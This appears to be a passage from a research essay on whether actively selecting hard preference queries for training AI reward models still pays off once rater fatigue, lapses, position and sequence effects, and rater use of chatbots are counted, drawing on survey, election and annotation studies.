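| Thirtieth | 0.075 | 23.3 points | 14.0 points |

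These figures are from Mechanical Turk, and the other sample gave similar results. Nearly all of the decline came between the first choice and the second, far too early for fatigue to explain it. People may have read the first table with special care and then settled into a routine. Or they may have started with the two familiar attributes, party and education, and paid more attention to the others once they knew the layout. The explained variation would then fall without any loss of effort, because it includes only those two attributes.

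The line is almost flat after the second choice, which is the best evidence against the idea that repetition quickly wears people out. Even if random answers caused the whole change between the second choice and the thirtieth, they would have increased by only 2% based on the effect of party, or 8% based on the effect of education.

A flat line can also result from two opposite trends that cancel out. Suppose that by the thirtieth choice, practice makes people 10% more consistent, while boredom makes them answer 10% of the time at random. Small effects scale roughly with both consistency and the share of answers that aren't random, so the measured effects would hardly change (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99). Boredom would then do little net harm in a survey of 30 choices, but it might do more in a longer job, because it may keep growing after people stop improving with practice.

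The researchers also caution that their respondents were used to surveys and had reasons to pay attention, and that presidential candidates are a familiar subject. They expect that fatigue might set in sooner with something like a complex policy proposal. They don't recommend as many as 30 choices, although they saw no sign of a breaking point.

### Ten weeks of labelling

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The students marked each tweet as positive, negative, neutral or one of two labels for unclear cases, working in batches of 500 between March and May. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh.

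This looks like severe fatigue. The researchers found another possible sign of it in how often the students gave consecutive tweets the same label. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4 or 1.5 tweets in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. But even a perfectly attentive person would produce runs averaging about 1.6 if the tweets arrived in random order with the final dataset's mix of labels. A slightly larger share of neutral tweets in the later batches could account for the rest. Runs of five or more also became more common for two of the students, which is somewhat stronger evidence.

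The students did not work long hours either. Their typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in training to under nine by the sixth batch. At that pace, a batch takes little more than an hour and the whole job takes perhaps ten hours over ten weeks. Most of the speed-up came between the first and second batches, while agreement was still high, so practice probably explains it.

The strongest predictor of agreement was whether the students had labelled a tweet at about the same time. Agreement was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute, and 0.65 when the labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues link the growing gaps between labels to university tests and deadlines, which fell around the later batches.

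The figure of 0.98 is hard to explain by the raters being fresh alone. Three people working independently will seldom reach the same tweet within a minute, yet this happened 901 times. The raters may have been sitting together, and they could have talked even though the software hid their labels from one another. The early agreement would then be too high, and part of the later decline would reflect the end of working side by side. The study gives a good reason to record when raters work, but it doesn't provide a usable estimate of fatigue.

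### A rater's working day

Thirty choices are a small part of a day's work. At the lawyers' median pace, 30 comparisons take about an hour, and a rater would make nearly 190 in six hours. The Mechanical Turk respondents received $1.25 for the whole survey, which suggests it took minutes rather than hours. Members of two German survey panels told Revilla and Hoehne (2020) that an online survey should ideally last 10 to 15 minutes, and 20 to 28 at most. Raters can take breaks, and good pay may keep them attentive for much longer than survey respondents.

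A fixed fee per query also rewards haste on long comparisons, as it does on near-ties. De Langis and colleagues kept the reading load even by giving each person an average of 300 to 350 words per query. An algorithm that picks queries by information gain alone would not balance the load this way. According to Business Insider, the engineers who compare code for Anthropic receive a fee for each task of about an hour, which leaves more time for each comparison but still rewards finishing early.

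Long texts also give raters a reason to paste both responses into a chatbot and copy its choice. The usual checks would probably miss these raters. They would get easy test questions right and give the same answer when a query was repeated, so their estimated lapse rate would be close to zero. Response times wouldn't reliably identify them either, because pasting two texts can take as long as skimming them.

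The developer would then be paying for a chatbot's preferences, which may differ a good deal from the rater's. Yang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 compare documents on the same legal tasks. The correlation between its ranking of the three quality levels and the lawyers' averaged 0.375 on a scale from −1 to 1. For the smaller GPT-5.4-mini it was 0.611. These figures are coarse because each task had only three levels to rank, but they suggest that the choice of chatbot would matter. We can't tell from the incentives alone how often paid raters use a chatbot this way.

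### Whether hard queries spoil later answers

Rater fatigue counts against active selection mainly if the hard queries it selects tire raters more than random ones do. If 100 selected queries are just as tiring as 100 random ones, fatigue gives no reason to prefer either method.

The experiments on long surveys compare early answers with late ones. They don't compare answers that follow a hard question with answers that follow an easy one, so there is very little direct evidence for or against the fourth premise.

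The study with 30 choices comes close to testing whether larger tables are more tiring, because it randomly assigned people to small or large tables. If they are, the effects should have shrunk sooner among people who saw 20 attributes each time than among those who saw four. But the main results combine everyone, and only about one respondent in eight had 20 attributes. If the effects had halved for this group by the thirtieth choice and stayed the same for everyone else, the average would have dropped by only about 6%. The actual drops after the second choice were 2% for party and 8% for education, so the average could hide a large loss among people with the largest tables.

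A small loss would be even harder to detect. In the invented example at the start, a hard query stopped being worthwhile when it reduced the value of each of the next twenty answers by 6%. For weak effects, the value of an answer is roughly proportional to the square of the effect, so a 6% loss of value would correspond to a drop of only 3% in the effect of party, from 23.8 points to 23.1. To detect that reliably, a researcher who gave hard queries to one random group and easy ones to another would need around 150,000 later answers from each group, about as many as the study with 30 choices collected from all of its Mechanical Turk respondents.

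## Effects of position and sequence

Position and sequence can change a rater's answer even when the rater is neither bored nor tired. A position effect comes from where a response appears on the screen, while a sequence effect comes from earlier queries. For example, a rater who has picked the left-hand response three times in a row may pick the right-hand one next because it seems due. Swapping the two responses reveals only position effects, so developers have to change the earlier queries to measure sequence effects.

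### Why near-ties are the most exposed

The response model adds the position effect b to the difference in quality and converts the sum into a probability. The table describes a rater with b = 0.4 who never lapses and takes the same care over every query.

| Quality of A minus quality of B | Chance of A without a position effect | Chance of A on the left | Chance of A on the right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
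| 0 | 50% | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| 2 | 88% | 92% | 83% | 8.5 points |
| 3 | 95% | 97% | 93% | 4 points |

If showing option A on the left adds b to the log-odds that a rater chooses it, the probability of that choice rises by roughly b × p(1 − p), where p is the probability without a position effect. Fisher information contains the same factor, p(1 − p), which is largest when p = 0.5. Designs that aim for even odds therefore tend to select the comparisons that position can sway most.

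A larger order effect on near-ties therefore doesn't prove satisficing. The second premise is true only if b itself rises. A developer can check this by showing each pair in both orders, converting A's two win rates to log-odds, and halving the difference. In the table, 92% and 83% give a b of about 0.4, and so do 60% and 40%. If A instead won 70% of near-ties from the left and 30% from the right, b would be about 0.85 there, and raters would be relying on position more when the choice was close.

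Skimming can widen the gap even if b stays the same. If long texts halve a rater's consistency, a pair with a quality difference of 2 behaves like a pair with a difference of 1, and the gap grows from 8.5 points to 16. By contrast, if 10% of raters click left without reading and the rest have no position effect, the gap is 10 points on both near-ties and easy queries.

### Response order in surveys and elections

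Krosnick's theory predicts that people who satisfice will favour the first acceptable option when they read a list, and the last when they hear one, because it is freshest in their minds. Both patterns occur. In the 1984 General Social Survey, interviewers showed people a card with 13 qualities a child might have and asked for the three most important. When honesty was third from the top, 66% of people chose it, compared with 48% when it was third from the bottom. The order had a larger effect on people with less education and smaller vocabularies.

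Order effects are much smaller with two options. In the Gallup telephone experiments that Holbrook and colleagues analysed, an option gained 2.2 percentage points on average when interviewers read it last instead of first. The gain was 2.9 points among people who had not finished high school and 0.6 among those with some college education. Harder wording increased the effect in the less educated groups but made almost no difference among people who had been to college. If difficult responses work like difficult questions, lawyers and engineers may be less affected by order than the general public.

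An average shift of 2.2 points is compatible with the 20-point shift in the table. Suppose nine people in ten have a firm view and the tenth is torn, with a b of 0.4. Order then shifts the torn group's answers by 20 points and hardly affects everyone else's, so the average shift is about 2 points. If an algorithm collected only the choices on which people were torn, the average shift would be closer to 20 points.

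Elections provide the largest body of evidence, because some American states vary the order of candidates' names. Miller and Krosnick (1998) found order effects in 48% of 118 races in Ohio. These nearly always helped the candidate listed first, by an average of 2.5%, and were stronger in races with little publicity. MacInnis, Miller and colleagues, in *Candidate name order effects in New Hampshire* (2021), found an advantage for the first name in 90% of 51 tests in primaries and 67% of 33 tests in general elections. In 2016, Donald Trump gained 1.7 points from being listed first and Hillary Clinton gained 1.5.

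The counts overstate the number of independent tests, since in a two-candidate race one candidate's gain is nearly the other's loss. Two of the researchers had also received pay from state politicians' campaign committees. But the general result, that candidates do better at the top of the ballot, is secure. Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025) found it again in *Alphabet Soup*, using more than 29,000 local elections in California, where officials draw a new random alphabet for each election to order the candidates.

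Many researchers attribute this to voters who know too little to choose. MacInnis and colleagues add a second explanation that fits near-ties better. A voter who has studied both candidates closely may find that their strengths and weaknesses almost cancel out, and then the order of the names can decide the choice. In an experiment reported in *Moderators of Candidate Name-Order Effects in Elections* (2015), people read about two invented candidates and voted for one. The results support both explanations. Name order had the most influence on people who had less information, made less effort or had weaker cognitive skills, and also on those who felt more ambivalent. The result for ambivalent voters matches the table's prediction for a constant b, so it doesn't show that they were careless.

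Name order had less influence in close races in New Hampshire, but this is weak evidence against the idea that order matters more to voters who face a near-tie. A race can be close because two equal camps each have a firm favourite, in which case few voters face a near-tie. The relationship also almost disappeared once the researchers controlled for publicity and other features of the races.

The direction of the effect is less predictable than its existence. *Does name order still matter for candidates in a presidential primary poll* (2017) reports no order effect in a web survey. Meredith and Salant found that candidates in the middle of the ballot lose most. But in the first experiment of *Order effects of ballot position without information-induced confirmatory bias*, where 720 people voted in a mock election among six meaningless parties, the parties at the two ends of the list got fewer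 votes. A developer would therefore be unwise to subtract a standard bonus for the first response.

### Position in comparisons of AI responses

For Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference dataset, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked three to five people to compare each pair of AI responses and say how much better one was. Raters could reject both responses as invalid but could not call them equally good, because the researchers wanted to discourage noncommittal answers. On average, raters preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%, with no overall preference in the rest.

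Most of this tilt was in slight preferences, which favoured Response 2 in 18.5% of tasks and Response 1 in 14.8%. Stronger preferences favoured Response 2 in 23.1% of tasks and Response 1 in 21.7%. Response 2 therefore won 56% of the slight preferences and 52% of the stronger ones. With roughly 9,000 tasks, the difference between these shares is too large to be due to chance.

The tilt toward Response 2 may not come from position, however. Wang and colleagues note that stronger models may have written Response 2 more often. Separate helpfulness scores for each response tilt the same way, by 39.3% to 33.9%, but they can't distinguish the two explanations, because raters saw both responses when they gave the scores. If stronger models caused the tilt, Response 2 should also have won more of the clear comparisons, but the tilt there is small. The pattern fits somewhat better with position influencing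 raters who find the choice close. This evidence is weak, though, because the measure of closeness comes from the same answers that position may have influenced.

*PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation of models in several languages, has the better design. It repeated 10% of the comparisons with the options flipped. Human raters gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average and showed no particular preference for either option, so position can have changed few of these verdicts. But the raters could decline to pick a winner, and did so in nearly half of the cases where both responses contained made-up content. Raters with that choice have less need to use position to break a near-tie. The published results also don't separate close pairs from clear ones, so they can't show whether b rises on near-ties.

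### Contrast and assimilation

An earlier item can push the next judgement in either direction. In a contrast effect, a good item raises the rater's standard, so the next one seems worse. In assimilation, the rater uses the last score as a starting point and doesn't move far enough from it, so the item after a good one scores too high. Raters may also commit the gambler's fallacy and feel that a "false" is due after several "true" answers in a row.

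In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) used existing datasets to test whether a worker's previous answer helped to predict the current one. They controlled for the correct answer, which came from experts or from the average of many workers. In one task, workers read about two events and judged which happened first. In another, they judged whether one sentence followed from another. Ten workers labelled each item.

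Among workers who agreed with the experts at least 60% of the time, giving one answer made them less likely to give it again on the next item. On an evenly balanced item about the order of events, the estimate implies that workers would answer "true" 43% of the time after a "true" and 57% after a "false". For the sentence task, the figures would be 48% and 52%. Either contrast or the gambler's fallacy could explain this. However, all ten workers saw each item after the same previous item, so the effect could have been exaggerated by where a few misleading items happened to fall in the sequence.

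Workers showed assimilation when they rated translations on a 100-point sliding scale. At least 15 workers rated each of 12 batches of 100 sentences. Translations scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a high-scoring translation than after a low-scoring one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because they had all seen the sentences in the same order.

Some of that gap may be real, since the sentences that followed good translations may have happened to be better. The regression, which adjusts for each sentence's average score, implies a gap of only about 0.07. But those averages include part of the sequence effect, so the true figure is probably between the two estimates. Among the good workers, the link between consecutive scores fell by about two-thirds from the first third of a batch to the last, whereas fatigue would strengthen it. Mathur and colleagues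 suggest that workers need time to settle on how to use the scale.

Sequence effects can also build up gradually. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) summarises a 2024 study by Beck, Eckman, Kreuter and others in which people judged whether tweets were hateful or offensive. The more tweets people had already labelled, the less likely they were to apply either label. The decline was statistically significant but small. Fatigue could cause it, but so could a shift in standards, if a rude tweet seems milder after dozens of worse ones.

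Preference queries should avoid part of this problem. If a superb legal memo makes the next two memos look poor, the choice between them may not change, because both look worse. A gradual shift in standards cancels out in the same way. These effects don't cancel when the earlier query changes how the rater sees only one of the two responses. For example, a rater who has just caught a mistake in a confident answer may distrust the more confident response in the next pair. The gambler's fallacy doesn't cancel either, because it affects the choice itself. The event-order task is probably a better guide to preference queries than the sliding scale, because workers in that task also chose between two possibilities.

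### What random order can fix

Randomly swapping the order of the two responses corrects most position effects with almost no extra effort. In the table's second row, A would win about 87% of the time on average, and a model fitted to those answers would estimate the difference in quality as 1.94 instead of 2. If the two responses were equally good, the average would be exactly 50%. Position still influences individual answers, but over many pairs its effect becomes noise instead of bias.

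Swapping leaves some bias if position helps one kind of response more than another. In elections, for example, Freeder and colleagues found that being listed first raised the chance of winning by almost nine percentage points for non-white women and by just under 2.5 for white men. If two responses are equally good, but b is 0.6 when A is on the left and only 0.2 when B is, A would win about 55% of the time with random positions.

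To reduce sequence effects, Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker the items in a separate random order. Each item then follows good items for some workers and poor ones for others, so averaging the answers tends to cancel the errors. This adds no questions, but the order can't depend on the workers' answers.

### When an algorithm chooses the order

Active selection breaks that requirement, as Eckman, Plank and Kreuter warned. A gradual drift in ratings then becomes hard to separate from differences in the material. If raters grow less willing to call tweets offensive, as in Beck's summary, a random order makes blatant and borderline tweets equally likely to come late, so the drift isn't concentrated in either kind. An algorithm that starts with a broad sample and then concentrates on uncertain predictions would show most of the borderline tweets late. The trained model could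 then learn to treat borderline tweets as milder than raters would have judged them at the start.

An early error can also change which queries come next. Suppose a rater's ideal answer is 300 words long, and the software starts by treating every length up to 800 words as equally likely. It offers a choice between 200 and 600 words. The rater would normally pick 200, but picks 600 after getting used to several long responses. If the software treats every answer as correct, it now rules out anything below 400 words. Its next queries compare 500 with 700, then 450 with 550. Even though the rater answers correctly from then on, the estimate can never fall below 400.

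Software that allows for mistakes can recover from a slip. If it expects 12% of answers to be wrong, it still gives an ideal below 400 words a 12% chance after the slip. Three correct answers to well-chosen queries raise this to 21%, 37% and then 65%, so a single slip takes a few queries to correct. A persistent sequence effect is more damaging, because each distorted answer helps to choose the next query, which can distort the next answer. As the estimate approaches the rater's real ideal, the two options also become equally good to the rater, and a small bias then has the most influence on the answer.

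Randomly swapping sides still works when an algorithm chooses the pair, because the algorithm doesn't need to control which side each option appears on. Swapping may matter more than usual here, because if the software always put on the left the option it currently ranks higher, any rater bias toward the left would keep confirming that ranking.

Query order is harder to randomise when one person answers a series that depends on their own earlier choices, as in the robotics experiments. When hundreds of raters share the work, the answers that led the algorithm to a query mostly come from other people, and each rater can see that query after a different, randomly chosen one. Early errors can still lead the algorithm to choose the wrong pairs, but the raters who judge those pairs need not have just answered the queries that led to them.

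## How much of the expected information survives

The argument's third premise was that shortcuts destroy a large part of the gain expected from selecting queries. A developer can calculate part of this loss. The response model shows how much information is left once the developer knows how much more often raters lapse on selected queries than on random ones, how much less consistently they answer, and how much longer they take.

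### The discount on a near-tie

At a quality difference of 0.2, a careful rater picks the better response 55% of the time, five points more often than a coin toss would. If the rater is half as consistent, this lead shrinks to 2.5 points, while the random scatter in the answers stays about the same. It takes four times as many answers to tell 52.5% from 50% as to tell 55% from 50%, so halving consistency leaves only a quarter of the information. A lapse rate of 50% would also halve the lead and have the same effect. For queries close to 50:50, the share of Fisher information that remains is

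share kept = (relative consistency)² × (relative share of answers without lapses)²

Both terms compare selected queries with random ones. Raters also lapse on random queries, so only the difference counts against active selection. A developer who pays by the hour also has to divide by the time raters take to answer a selected query relative to a random one.

In Huber and Zwerina's choice experiments, utility balance cut the number of respondents needed by 10% to 50%. If a design needs 25% fewer answers, each answer provides 33% more information. The table shows how much worse the answers would have to be to cancel such gains, assuming that raters lapse on 5% of random queries.

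| Reduction in answers needed | Gain per answer | Fall in consistency that cancels it | Lapse rate that cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 5% | 10% |
| 25% | 33% | 13% | 18% |
| 50% | 100% | 29% | 33% |

If lapses rise from 5% to 15%, a gain of 33% shrinks to about 7%. If the answers also take 20% longer, the developer gets about 11% less information per hour than with random selection. If instead consistency is 5% lower on selected queries, lapses rise from 5% to 10%, and answers take 10% longer, the 33% gain becomes a loss of about 2%. A developer might not notice any of these smaller changes.

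Larger gains are much harder to cancel. In the theorem described earlier, a rule that concentrates on near-ties reduces the number of answers needed from about 10,000 to about 200. Consistency would have to fall by 86% to cancel this fifty-fold gain.

Some of the losses in earlier sections are small by comparison. If random answers caused the whole decline after the second choice in the study with 30 choices, they removed about 4% of the information judging by the effect of party, or 15% judging by education. The loss could be much larger in the hotel experiment, where only 22% of the information would remain if inattention alone caused the drop with 18 extra attributes. That loss would cancel even a fourfold gain, but as noted earlier, it is an upper limit.

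People who design choice experiments usually leave out this discount. Ribeiro, Carson and colleagues (2016) write in *Possible design-induced artifacts associated with designs for discrete choice experiments* that work in the field has almost always assumed that a design affects how precise the results are but not how people answer. They tested this assumption on four datasets by checking whether some set of weights could predict all of a person's choices. Their results suggest that the design can influence the answers. But their measure also depends on which queries a design contains, so it can't be converted directly into a percentage of information lost.

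### Lapses also spoil clear choices

A constant lapse rate removes a smaller share of the information from near-ties than from clear choices. If raters answer 20% of all queries at random, a query at 50:50 loses 36% of its Fisher information, while a query at 88:12 loses 57%.

When careful raters split 88:12, the developer estimates the size of the difference between the responses from how rarely raters pick the worse one. Lapses raise that response's share of answers from 12% to about 20%, and about half of those answers are random clicks. At 50:50, random clicks split the same way as careful answers, so they dilute the careful answers without changing the split.

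How much this matters depends on what the developer wants to learn. Fisher information measures how well an answer refines an estimate that is already roughly right, while expected information gain, in the earlier two-hypothesis example, measures how well an answer distinguishes two opposite tastes. The table shows how a 20% lapse rate affects each.

| Difference in quality | Chance of picking the better response, without and with lapses | Fisher information lost | Bits lost |
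|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% and 54% | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 88% and 80% | 57% | 39% |
| 10 | over 99.9% and 90% | over 99.9% | 47% |

On both measures, a given lapse rate removes a larger share of the information as the choice becomes clearer. Lapses are therefore a reason to avoid near-ties only if raters lapse more often on them than on other queries. If raters lapse on 20% of queries at 88:12, near-ties lose a larger share of their Fisher information only when their lapse rate exceeds about 35%. For information measured in bits, the threshold is only 22%.

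This obstacle applies less to the argument about long comparisons. The texts in a long comparison can differ greatly in quality, which is when lapses do the most damage. If raters also skim long texts and lapse more often on them, the long query loses information for both reasons.

### Turning retest agreement into a loss

Developers seldom know the lapse rate, but they can repeat queries. If raters always have a favourite and the error rate is the same for every pair, as Clayton and colleagues assume, the retest agreement r gives the loss directly:

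effective number of answers = (2r − 1) × actual number of answers

With an error rate of 15%, for example, an attribute that raises an option's chances by 20 points appears to raise them by only 14. A researcher needs about twice as many answers to measure the smaller effect with the same relative precision. Retest agreement at this error rate is about 75%, so the formula puts the share of value kept at 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. By the same formula, the answers in Clayton and colleagues' main survey kept between 46% and 62% of their value, depending on the experiment.

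The formula applies to an average effect over many pairs, such as the effect of a candidate's party. It fails for near-ties, because an attentive but indifferent rater also has a retest agreement of 50%. The formula then gives zero, as if the rater's answers carried no information.

The earlier train example shows why they are not. A traveller who values an hour at $20 will choose the faster train half the time when it costs $20 more. If they valued the hour at $25, they would choose that train about 73% of the time. A run of evenly split answers at $20 is therefore good evidence that the value is close to $20, even though each answer is as unpredictable as a coin toss.

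The discount formula is also misleading for clearer choices. A rater who follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly at a quality difference of 2 repeats an answer 79% of the time, so the discount formula would give a loss of 42%. But a selection rule based on information gain already subtracts this noise when it scores the query, so a developer who also applied the discount would count the noise twice.

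The developer should compare the observed agreement on a pair with the agreement that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts for it. But as the earlier table of retest agreement showed, this comparison can't reveal lapses on near-ties, where a figure for lapses matters most to the argument.

### Errors that more answers don't remove

These discounts don't account for shortcuts that bias the answers in one direction. Suppose raters skim, and their liking for long texts adds 0.3 to the apparent quality of the longer response. If the shorter response is better by 2, it will appear better by 1.7, which is a small error. If it is better by only 0.2, the longer one will appear better by 0.1, and collecting more answers will make the developer more confident in that wrong result.

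A rule that repeats a near-tied comparison until its ranking is settled is especially vulnerable to a bias toward longer responses, because it uses most of its queries on pairs that a small bias can reverse. Each reversal does little harm by itself, but if the same bias reverses many pairs, the reward model will learn to reward length itself, which could affect its scores for every other response.

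### Trials with people labelling live

The discount formula needs figures that few studies provide. Trials that compare active with random selection can measure the net result directly if people answer the selected queries during the trial. Two early trials did this with labelling tasks.

In *Investigating the Effects of Selective Sampling on the Annotation Task*, Hachey, Alex and Becker (2005) asked two astrophysics doctoral students to mark the names of telescopes, celestial objects and similar items in astronomy abstracts. The researchers trained two models on different features of the text and selected the sentences on which the models disagreed most. The final model needed about 24,000 tokens of labelled text to reach a given score with these sentences, 38.5% fewer than the roughly 39,000 it needed with random ones.

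To look for a hidden drawback of the selection rule, the researchers then took 1,000 random sentences that both students had labelled and ranked them by how strongly the rule would have favoured each one. The students agreed less on sentences near the top of the ranking, and higher-ranked sentences also tended to take longer to label per token.

The extra labelling time was too small to cancel the saving. The selected sentences would have had to take 63% longer per token to offset the 38.5% reduction in tokens, but average times per token differed by less than 50% between groups of sentences in the sorted list. The real saving was probably larger than the published figure, because both totals seem to include about 15,000 tokens of starting material. If so, the students labelled roughly 9,000 new tokens instead of 24,000.

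The lower agreement may have come from hard judgements rather than carelessness. Hachey and colleagues attribute almost all of the disagreements to where a phrase begins and ends, such as whether "at 1.47 GHz" belongs to the name of a signal. But they also count a phrase that one student missed as this kind of disagreement, so their count can't separate hard judgements from skipped ones. The students had also read the sorted sentences in random order, so the analysis can't show the effect of reading many hard sentences in a row.

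Baldridge and Palmer (2009), in *How well does active learning actually work?*, measured how long labelling took. Two linguists labelled the grammatical parts of words in Uspanteko, a Mayan language. One had worked on the language extensively, while the other had never seen it and used a dictionary. The software picked clauses either at random or by choosing those on which its predictions were least certain. In half the conditions, it also showed the linguist its best guess at the labels.

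The researchers compared the resulting models over the first 12,500 seconds of labelling, about three and a half hours. The table shows how much selecting uncertain clauses reduced the model's errors compared with random selection, and how accurate the linguists' labels were.

| Linguist and condition | Reduction in the model's errors | Label accuracy, random clauses | Label accuracy, uncertain clauses |
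|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, no suggestions | 5.8% | 70% | 61% |
| Non-expert, no suggestions | 6.6% | 74% | 60% |
| Expert, with suggestions | 4.5% | 68% | 60% |
| Non-expert, with suggestions | −9.1% | 73% | 60% |

The labels were 9 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the uncertain clauses, yet selection was still worthwhile in three of the four comparisons, even after the researchers accounted for all the time spent. Label accuracy alone was therefore a poor guide to whether the method worked.

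The accuracy figures partly reflect honest disagreement, because Baldridge and Palmer scored the labels against an older analysis of the language that the expert no longer fully accepted. For almost 9% of the items, the expert used a label for Spanish loans that the older analysis did not contain. But both linguists also contradicted themselves more on uncertain clauses than on random ones. When a clause came up twice, once with suggestions and once without, the non-expert repeated 78% of the labels on uncertain clauses and 87% on random ones. The expert repeated 88% and 91%. Each figure for random clauses is based on only about 50 clauses.

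When software selects the items it is least certain about, the labels it suggests for them will be its worst guesses. The expert could overrule these suggestions, but the non-expert may have trusted them and so fed the software's mistakes back into the model as labels. The same could happen if a developer showed raters an AI model's opinion of each pair.

This trial also shows how the unit used to measure work can inflate the gain. In simulations with perfect labels, selecting uncertain clauses reduced errors by 7.9% when the researchers measured work in clauses, but by only 4.6% when they measured it in the grammatical parts within clauses. The selection rule tended to pick longer clauses, even though it averaged uncertainty over each clause's parts. More than 40% of the apparent gain therefore came from extra work that counting clauses left out. Counting a comparison of two long legal memos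 as one query would also understate the work.

Both trials count against a strong version of the third premise, but each had only two labellers, who applied grammatical or astronomical categories rather than expressing preferences. Baldridge and Palmer also alternated between conditions every ten clauses. If uncertain clauses tired the linguists, their labels on some of the random clauses would have suffered too, so comparing the conditions would not have revealed the effect.

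### Answers collected beforehand

Many tests of active preference learning reuse answers that people have already given. Researchers take pairs that raters have judged, hide the answers, and reveal each one only when the algorithm selects that pair.

Such a replay captures some of the effect of careless answers. If a near-tie or a long text made the original rater careless, the algorithm receives that careless answer when it selects the pair. The replay doesn't capture any change in behaviour when raters see one hard pair after another. It therefore bears on the second premise, about harder queries, but not on the fourth, about spillover.

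*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* includes a replay on a public Anthropic dataset of human choices between responses. The researchers revealed 50 answers at a time and repeated the procedure 50 times. Their rule, which favours pairs whose better response is still in doubt, predicted the remaining human choices more accurately than random selection and four other methods. So at least one rule that favours near-ties keeps some of its advantage with real human answers, including any lapses they contain.

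However, the test can't separate raters' real preferences from their shortcuts, because the answers the model has to predict come from the same dataset as the ones it learns from. If raters favour long responses because they skim, a model that learns this habit will predict their other choices better and so score better in the replay.

Not every rule that seeks uncertain predictions did well. In a simulation with 100 pairs, 40 of them close, a simple rule always chose the pair with a predicted difference nearest to zero. It used its queries on the close pairs and learned too little about many of the easy ones. It did clearly worse than random selection even though the simulated raters never tired or took shortcuts, so a rule like this has no gain over random selection for fatigue to reduce.

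The least favourable result with human answers comes from *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026), which used 12 simulated control tasks, such as walking robots, a robotic hand that twirls a pen, and mazes. The algorithm could choose 60 comparisons from a pool of 150,000, and it selected them by expected information gain. Zhou and Biyik tried five ways of estimating the reward model's uncertainty.

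The researchers first used artificial raters who followed the Bradley–Terry formula and picked the worse movement 5% to 15% of the time. Active selection was significantly better than random selection with three of the five methods. With the researchers' own method, it showed a small gain that could have been chance, and with the fifth it did slightly worse than random. Even with raters who behaved as the formula assumes, the gain depended heavily on how well the software estimated its own uncertainty. Active selection also lost its advantage in the researchers' two best methods when they replaced information gain with the plain entropy of the prediction, which ignores the rater's own uncertainty.

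In an appendix, they repeated the test with answers that Yuan and colleagues collected from crowdworkers in 2023. This time, none of the five methods did better with active selection than with random selection.

No method learned to predict the crowdworkers' answers well, however it chose the queries, but the test can't show that carelessness was the cause. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the crowdworkers wanted different things, while the software modeled them as sharing one set of preferences. If half of the crowd prefers a fast robot and half prefers a smooth one, even attentive answers will keep contradicting each other, and the software will have trouble fitting either preference. The crowdworkers also gave their answers before the experiment, so its query selection could not have tired them. The null result covers pooled crowd answers about simulated movements with a budget of 60 queries,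 and doesn't extend to a single rater or to text.

With the artificial raters, the five methods produced reward models that differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences. But the simulated robots trained on these reward models performed about equally well. Extra information about preferences doesn't always lead to better behaviour, so losing information may sometimes matter less than the discount formula suggests.

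### How much there was to lose with AI judges

Some of the largest recent comparisons use AI models as judges. These comparisons don't measure fatigue, but they show how much active selection gains without it. If the gain is small even then, a modest loss of human attention could cancel it.

Oh and colleagues found almost no gain from active selection over random selection. They trained four language models with up to 7 billion parameters to be more harmless, more helpful or better at following instructions. They used AI judges ranging from a weak reward model to OpenAI's GPT-5, and Muldrew's rule for active selection. With one of the stronger reward models as judge, random and active selection produced about equally good versions of a small Qwen model. With GPT-5-mini as judge, active selection did worse than random selection.

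Active selection did help in one case, training the small model Gemma-2B to be harmless. Random selection sometimes ruined the model's general abilities. Its average score on standard tests fell by about 10 points with one judge and 12 with another, though the results varied enormously between runs. With active selection, the score hardly changed. This is a benefit to the stability of training, not to how much the model learns from each answer.

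Each round of active selection also took about 20 times as long as a random one because of the extra computation. That matters a lot when an AI judge answers almost for free, but it would matter less to a developer who pays lawyers $400 an hour and can run the computation overnight.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* reports a much better result. For each prompt, the researchers generated responses with 30 language models and used two new selection rules to look for pairs with a large difference in quality. An AI judge then scored the chosen responses for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well they followed instructions. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs did better on a set of four tests than models trained on 60,000 random pairs.

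Both studies used rules that favour large predicted differences, so the rules alone don't explain the conflicting results, but the pools of responses might. Oh and colleagues drew each pair from the model they were training, whose responses probably resembled one another. The other study used responses from 30 models of very different quality, which gave its selection rule a much more varied pool.

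Older rules did badly even with this varied pool. The table shows, in percentage points, how much training improved the language model's average score on the four tests and a separate reward model's score on a test of how well it judges responses.

| How the pairs were chosen | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two older rules that look for the best response | 1.6 and 2.3 | 23.0 and 22.4 |
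| Two new rules that look for large differences | 12.7 and 12.0 | 31.2 and 33.9 |
| A small and a large Qwen model, with no judge | 13.7 | 10.0 |

The older rules that look for the best response often paired two strong responses and did worse than random selection on both measures. The rule that picks the most uncertain comparison gained 1.9 points on the reward-model test, just under the 2 points the researchers treat as meaningful. If people answered these queries less carefully than the AI judge did, little or no advantage would remain.

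The bottom row shows why the sixfold saving is a poor measure of information from raters. In that condition, the researchers collected no judgements and assumed that a response from a large Qwen model was better than one from a small Qwen model. The trained language model still did as well as with the best selection rules. Much of the benefit in that test must come from the contrast between a good and a bad response, regardless of who or what labels them. The reward-model test depends more on the judgements, since the same method scored far below random selection there.

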